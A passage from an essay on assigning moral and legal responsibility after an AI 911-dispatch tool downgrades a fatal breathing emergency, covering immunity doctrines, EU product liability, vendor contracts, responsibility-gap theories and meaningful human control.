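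In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) considers whether a military officer should be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Officers who order artillery fire accept the risk that shells will land off target, and they are responsible if that happens. Sparrow doubts that this reasoning works for weapons that choose their own targets. He argues that the more a weapon decides for itself, the less fair it is to blame whoever sent it.

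A dispatch tool is much more like artillery because it applies the same model to every call until someone updates it, and the agency can measure how often it is wrong. The commander's better excuse is that nobody had passed on those measurements, whereas an artillery officer normally knows how accurate the guns are.

Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), argues that commanders can be responsible because they have control. He limits this claim to commanders who can choose whether to deploy the weapon, when deploying it risks harm and holding it back does not. The control room doesn't fit these conditions neatly. If the director had ordered the tool to stay on, the commander had no such choice. Switching it off is also risky, because a more urgent call might then wait behind one about a sprained ankle. The commander therefore had to compare two risks, and deserves blame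 mainly for lowering the threshold without asking how that would affect the error rate.

American courts often protect this kind of decision. Under federal law, and similar rules in many states, the government is immune when officials use their discretion on policy matters, such as how to divide a limited budget between shifts. The US Supreme Court held in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) that the federal immunity does not apply when a binding rule leaves the official no choice. If the agency's written policy had fixed the threshold at 95%, the lower setting would have broken that rule, and the family would have a better claim. An agency that writes clear limits for its AI tools makes it easier for courts to enforce those limits against it, which may be one reason some agencies keep their policies vague.

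### The agency

All four parties can point out that the man might have lived if somebody else had acted differently. This problem of many hands, described earlier as an obstacle for outsiders trying to reconstruct a decision, is also a problem of fairness. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whom Elish cites, listed many hands in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability for computer systems. The others were bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software without accepting liability for it.

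It may seem that blaming one party more means blaming the others less, but a simple model shows why this is wrong. Suppose each of the four could have taken a precaution that had an independent 50% chance of preventing the error:

- If nobody takes a precaution, the error always gets through.
- If one party does, it gets through half the time.
- If all four do, it gets through one time in sixteen, or about 6%.

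The operator, commander, agency and vendor could each have halved the risk by acting alone. Those halves add up to 200%, so responsibility does not have to total 100%. Courts sometimes divide compensation into shares that do total 100%, but those shares only settle how much each party pays. Judging the vendor severely is therefore no reason to judge the agency's director less severely.

The agency differs from the other three because it could have coordinated them. It could have read the manual, told the trainers about gasping, fixed the threshold and hired more dispatchers. A small 911 centre may have no one who can evaluate a model, but it could still have asked the vendor which calls the tool gets wrong. The main argument against making the agency pay is that the money may come from the budget that funds its dispatchers, so later callers could get worse service.

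In the United States, the family would face several legal obstacles:

1. *Governmental immunity.* People can sue a state only as far as it consents, and local governments have varying degrees of protection. State laws usually give partial consent, often with a cap on damages, a short deadline for giving notice, and continued immunity for policy decisions.
2. *The public duty doctrine.* In many states, an emergency service owes its duty to the public as a whole and not to any individual, unless it has formed a special relationship with that person.
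3. *911 immunity statutes.* Many states exclude claims over emergency calls unless the conduct was grossly negligent, reckless or wilful. Some also protect companies that supply 911 systems, under definitions written with telephone networks in mind.
4. *The limits of civil-rights law.* Federal law lets people sue over violations of the US Constitution, but courts rarely find that the Constitution guarantees a rescue.

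*De Long v. County of Erie* (1983) shows how a family can overcome the public duty doctrine. Amalia DeLong called 911 about a burglar, and the call-taker told her that help would come right away but recorded the wrong address. The burglar killed her. New York's highest court upheld an award of $800,000 because she had relied on the promise when she might have fled or called someone else. In *Cuffy v. City of New York* (1987), the same court listed the requirements for a special relationship: a promise or action by the city, knowledge that inaction could lead to harm, direct contact, and justified reliance.

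The husband's family could use this argument if the dispatcher told the wife that help was on its way and she therefore did not drive him to hospital or fetch a neighbour who knew first aid. New York courts have sometimes accepted contact by a close relative in place of contact by the victim. Oddly, the rule lets an agency reduce its liability by promising callers less.

Illinois abolished the doctrine in *Coleman v. East Joliet Fire Protection District* (2016). A woman had told 911 that she couldn't breathe, but a second dispatcher got no answer from her and recorded only an unknown medical emergency. Crews left when nobody came to the door, and she died. The ruling let her family go to trial, but they still had to show wilful and wanton conduct because the state's immunity statutes remained. For the husband's family, the director's unread manual probably amounts to ordinary negligence.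 Keeping the tool running after two similar deaths would look much more like recklessness.

A civil-rights claim would be harder. In *Archie v. City of Racine* (1988), a dispatcher refused to send an ambulance to a woman who was struggling to breathe and told her to breathe into a paper bag. She died, but a federal appeals court found no constitutional violation. Most federal appeals courts allow claims when officials create or increase a danger, so the family might argue that the ambulance would have come if the agency had not turned it away. They would still need to show more than negligence. To make the city itself pay, they would have to show that a policy or custom caused the violation. An official decision to use the tool could count as a policy, but that would matter only if there was a constitutional violation.

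In English law, an ambulance service can owe a patient a duty of care once it accepts the call, but the police usually owe callers no such duty. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), the Court of Appeal held that an ambulance service owed this duty to a woman having an asthma attack, whom its ambulance took about forty minutes to reach without a good explanation. In *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015), a woman called 999 to say that her former partner was threatening her. One force passed the call to another without mentioning the threat to kill her, the second force lowered its priority, and he killed her before officers arrived. The UK Supreme Court rejected her family's negligence claim by five votes to two but let their claim under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to life, go ahead. Under these rulings, a software error that delayed the response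 could make an ambulance service liable in negligence, but usually not a police force.

AI policies often don't fill the gap that immunity leaves. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a duty that binds an agency from a right that an affected person can invoke. North Carolina's framework, for instance, directs state agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but gives them no enforceable right. If an agency under a similar rule had not told callers about its tool, its superiors could reprimand it, but a family could not sue over the missing notice.

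### The vendor

The vendor can say that it disclosed the flaw. Sparrow accepts this defence for weapons, reasoning that if a manufacturer makes a limitation clear to the buyer, whoever uses the weapon anyway takes on the responsibility. But the disclosure has to be clear, and a dispatcher working at night will not see a warning on page 41 of a manual, even if it satisfies the vendor's lawyers. Disclosure also does not fully excuse a flaw that is easy to fix. The engineers could have stopped the tool from downgrading any call in which someone mentions breathing or snoring.

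They could also foresee the harm, at least as a rough number of errors. If a city receives 400 calls a year about gasping patients and the tool misreads one in twenty, it will misread about 20. Nobody could have predicted that this man's call would be one of them, but the vendor could have warned the agency to expect roughly that many.

In the EU, the family's strongest claim may be against the vendor, under the Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). It replaces a 1985 law that left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on the agency's computers or in the vendor's cloud. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Liability is strict, so the family has to prove a defect, the harm and a causal link, but not that anyone was careless.

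A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When the very purpose of a product is to prevent harm, courts must also consider any failure to do so. The vendor would presumably reply that its tool exists to manage a queue. Proving the claim would work roughly as follows:

1. The family presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the recording and the log entry for the prompt.
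2. The court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, including test results, while protecting trade secrets as far as necessary.
3. If the vendor fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the family shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the death.
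4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the family needs to show only that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, and the court presumes the rest.
5. The vendor may rebut any of these presumptions.

The one-in-twenty figure would probably come out at the second step. The vendor could not reduce what it owed the family by pointing to the dispatcher's click, because under the directive a third party's contribution does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The vendor could still try to recover part of the money from the agency under national law.

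The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older tools stay under the 1985 law, but a substantial modification, including one made through a software update, can bring a tool under the directive. Families can't use a breach of the AI Act's duties for emergency-call tools to trigger the presumption of a defect until those duties begin in December 2027.

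Much also depends on national law. Member states have to transpose the directive by the same date in December 2026, and they often miss such deadlines. A person generally can't enforce a directive against a private company. In a country that is late, the family would have to ask the court to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, or seek compensation from the state for failing to act. Before suing, the family's lawyer would need to check both when the vendor supplied the tool and whether the national law is in force.

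The Product Liability Directive is mainly useful against vendors. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, which could also have covered agencies. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

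The withdrawal matters less to this family than it may seem. According to its recitals, the proposal did not need to cover harm from a human decision when the AI system had only given advice, because a claimant could trace the harm to the human in the usual way. The drafters apparently assumed that the person receiving the advice would really decide, and overlooked cases such as a dispatcher who accepts it with a click after three seconds.

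American product law varies by state, and courts disagree about software. In the closest precedent, *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued over a risk score that New Jersey judges used in bail decisions, after a man released under that system killed her son. A federal appeals court held that the score was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because it consisted of information and recommendations. The foundation that created the score did not sell it commercially, so a company that licenses dispatch software might not get the same result. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product claims about a chatbot app proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The husband's family should therefore focus on the design, such as the lack of a block on breathing calls, more than on the recommendation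 itself.

Contracts can also shift the cost. A typical software contract caps the vendor's liability, often at a year's fees, and states that the customer is responsible for all decisions. Some require the customer to indemnify the vendor, meaning to repay what the vendor loses in lawsuits, though state law may limit an agency's power to agree to this. Suppose an agency pays $250,000 a year, the cap is one year's fees, and a victim's family wins $5 million from the agency. The agency could recover at most $250,000 from the vendor, or 5% of the award, even if a court thought the vendor was mostly at fault.

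Such a clause binds only the parties that signed it, so it doesn't stop the family from suing the vendor. The EU directive also bars vendors from using a contract to exclude or limit their liability to injured people. In a US state where the agency is immune and the tool does not count as a product, however, the family may recover nothing. Agencies could at least ask for a higher cap for deaths and injuries, a duty to report known errors prominently, and access to test results after an incident. A large city has some chance of getting these terms, but a rural county may have to join with others to get them.

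### The software itself

An AI recommendation tool is not a serious candidate for discipline, but philosophers have considered whether a more advanced machine could be responsible. Sparrow argues that only something that can be punished can be responsible, and that punishment requires the offender to suffer in a way we take seriously. Someone could switch off or damage a machine, but he finds it hard to imagine the machine suffering as a result. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues the opposite, in reply to the objection that autonomous weapons leave nobody to punish.

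Companies have legal personality even though they can't suffer, so suffering isn't a requirement for it. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider "electronic person" status for the most sophisticated robots. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and by 2020 the Parliament had concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality. In practice, software owns nothing, so somebody, most likely the vendor or the agency, would have to give it money or insurance to pay the people it harms. A court can already order the vendor or agency to pay. Making the software a separate legal person could even help them by limiting their losses to what they had put in.

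*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) gives a better reason to revisit the question: an AI system might keep running when nobody can identify its owner. This reason doesn't apply to a dispatch tool, which has a vendor, a contract and a customer.

### Whether there is a responsibility gap

If the software can't be responsible and nobody else fully controls it, perhaps no one is. Matthias called this the responsibility gap. His argument runs as follows:

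1. People are responsible for a machine only as far as they control it.
2. Traditionally, an operator who follows the manual has control, and the manufacturer answers if the machine doesn't work as the manual describes.
3. A machine that learns while it runs can change its own rules, so neither of them can predict what it will do.
4. Neither has enough control over some of its actions to be responsible for them.
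5. Society must therefore give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility no longer cover everything they do.

One of his examples is a lift that learns traffic patterns in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted itself to the building. Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about weapons by ruling out the programmer, the officer and the machine. He added that if nobody can be responsible for the deaths a weapon causes, using it in war is unethical.

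Matthias was too quick to dismiss the idea of having a human expert check the machine's answers. He argued that if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. But agencies do pair dispatch tools with experts, and the difficulty is that those experts are busy. Sparrow saw more clearly that a version of the problem of assigning responsibility remains when a pilot has the final say but relies on a computer to tell friend from foe.

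However, Matthias's argument doesn't fit the dispatch tool very well. The tool's model did not change between testing and use, its engineers had measured the error that killed the man, and each of the four parties could have prevented it. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that institutions create any AI accountability gap through deliberate or negligent choices, and that the gap is not inherent in the technology. That seems right in this case, but it would be less convincing if a model failed in a way that careful testing could not have revealed.

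Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), is sceptical for other reasons. He argues that those who worry about gaps have not made clear when they arise, and that even if gaps exist, it is far from obvious why they are so bad. He thinks people can prevent most of the feared consequences in other ways. Society already copes with accidents that are nobody's fault. Matthias himself mentions a Mars rover that falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Its operator on Earth is not to blame, and everyone shares the loss. Insurance and taxes spread the losses from ordinary accidents, and a public fund could compensate families after a dispatch error without waiting for proof of fault.

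Money would not meet all of the family's needs, though. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on crisis technology, divides the responsibility gap into four gaps and concludes that simply appointing a human supervisor does not close them. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) credits this division to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci.

| Gap | Meaning | In the husband's case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Nobody can fairly take the blame | Small, because several people made avoidable mistakes |
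| Moral accountability | Nobody involved can explain a decision | Partial, because the dispatcher can explain the click but perhaps nobody can explain the 91% |
| Public accountability | Citizens get no explanation from public bodies | Large if immunity ends the lawsuit before any evidence comes out |
| Active responsibility | Nobody is aware, able and motivated enough to prevent the harm | Large, because the people who knew of the flaw did not run the control room |

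Königs's scepticism is most persuasive about culpability. A fund could pay the widow, but it would not provide an explanation of why the ambulance turned away or require anyone to read page 41 before the next call.

The culpability gap may widen as systems become more independent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) expects AI agents to make hundreds of decisions across a network, too many for a person to review one by one. It suggests that negligence law could close part of the gap but is hard to apply when nobody could have foreseen the agent's action. Strict liability partly avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone being careless. Matthias has moved towards economics and power, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

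### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to prevent the gap by designing for *meaningful human control*, a phrase from debates about autonomous weapons that many governments accepted before anyone had defined it precisely. They propose two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that to know something, a person must also be disposed to believe otherwise if it were false. For the dispatch tool, the test has two parts:

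- If the man were only asleep, the tool would recommend a lower priority.
- If he were in cardiac arrest, it would not.

The second part matters most, and good results in ordinary tests don't guarantee it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was really detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. The dispatch tool may likewise have learned that the word "snoring" usually goes with harmless calls, without detecting anything about breathing.

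They do not require perfection and accept that the necessary reliability depends on the use. One error in every twenty calls involving gasping is surely too many if an error can be fatal. But the agency could meet the condition without a better model by keeping every call about breathing away from the tool, just as a city can use separate lanes to keep self-driving cars away from cyclists.

*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. In the husband's case, nobody understood both. The engineers understood the flaw but thought the agency would deal with it. The commander and director knew they were in charge of the control room but overestimated the tool. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe almost the same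 situation with programmers and military commanders, and conclude that there is a responsibility gap even though everyone knows who is formally in command.

These conditions don't require a person to approve each decision. A pre-authorised gas valve could meet them if the person who approved it understood it properly, while a tool could fail both even with a dispatcher clicking "accept". They also don't guarantee good conduct. A director who knew that the tool would kill several people a year and used it anyway to save money would have meaningful control of it. The conditions still help accountability, because the director could not claim ignorance.

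A weakness of the theory is that someone still has to make the hardest judgements, namely which reasons are relevant and how reliably the system must respond to them. A director trying to cut waiting times would probably answer differently from a patient's family.

### Naming someone in advance

An agency could try to close the responsibility gap by naming a responsible official before the tool goes live. *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2013) proposes "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing would accept responsibility in advance for an autonomous machine's actions, even if that agreement were their only causal link to those actions. The prestige of the office would be their reward for taking the risk.

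Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, quotes Sparrow's objection that we can make an officer answer for the machine only if we accept that officers will sometimes be held entirely responsible for things they did not control. Volunteering for this role makes it less unfair, but it doesn't make the officer guilty, just as a fire chief who promises to take the blame for any lightning strike is not at fault when one happens.

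Someone who knowingly chooses to use a risky system can be responsible for the harm it causes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin. Similarly, a director who approves a tool after reading that it misreads one in twenty calls involving gasping can fairly be held responsible for the deaths that result. This is partly because the director agreed to be responsible, but more because they knew the risk and chose to accept it.

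Whether an appointment closes the gap depends on what comes with it. Compare two officials at the same agency:

| | Official A | Official B |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Receives test results, error reports and complaints | Receives a yearly summary from the vendor |
| Power | Can suspend the tool tonight without asking anyone | Can recommend a review |
| Resources | Has a budget for testing and training | Has this duty on top of a full-time job |
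| Duty after a death | Explains the decision to use the tool and what they did about known risks | Apologises and resigns |

Naming Official A narrows the active responsibility gap, because someone now has the knowledge, power and motive to prevent the death. It also narrows the public accountability gap if A has to answer to the council or another outside body. Naming Official B mostly selects a person to blame and creates a moral crumple zone higher up the organisation. B has the kind of oversight role that Gaube and colleagues warn about, which makes people responsible without giving them the means to prevent harm.

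British banking has used a version of the first arrangement since 2016. Banks must assign senior managers to specified areas. If a bank breaks the rules in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager only by showing that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The same standard would suit AI in a control room. An official who had tested the tool, set its threshold and suspended it at the first sign of trouble would have to explain a death but would not deserve to be punished for it.

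Appointing a named official can do harm if others treat it as permission to stop worrying. The vendor might stop sending warnings, and the commander might lower a threshold, assuming the official has approved it. The appointment should therefore list what the other parties still have to do, and the official should have the power to make them do it. In the husband's case, a useful appointment would have required the official to sign a page stating that the tool confuses gasping with snoring, and allowed the official to refuse to switch it on until the vendor had fixed it.
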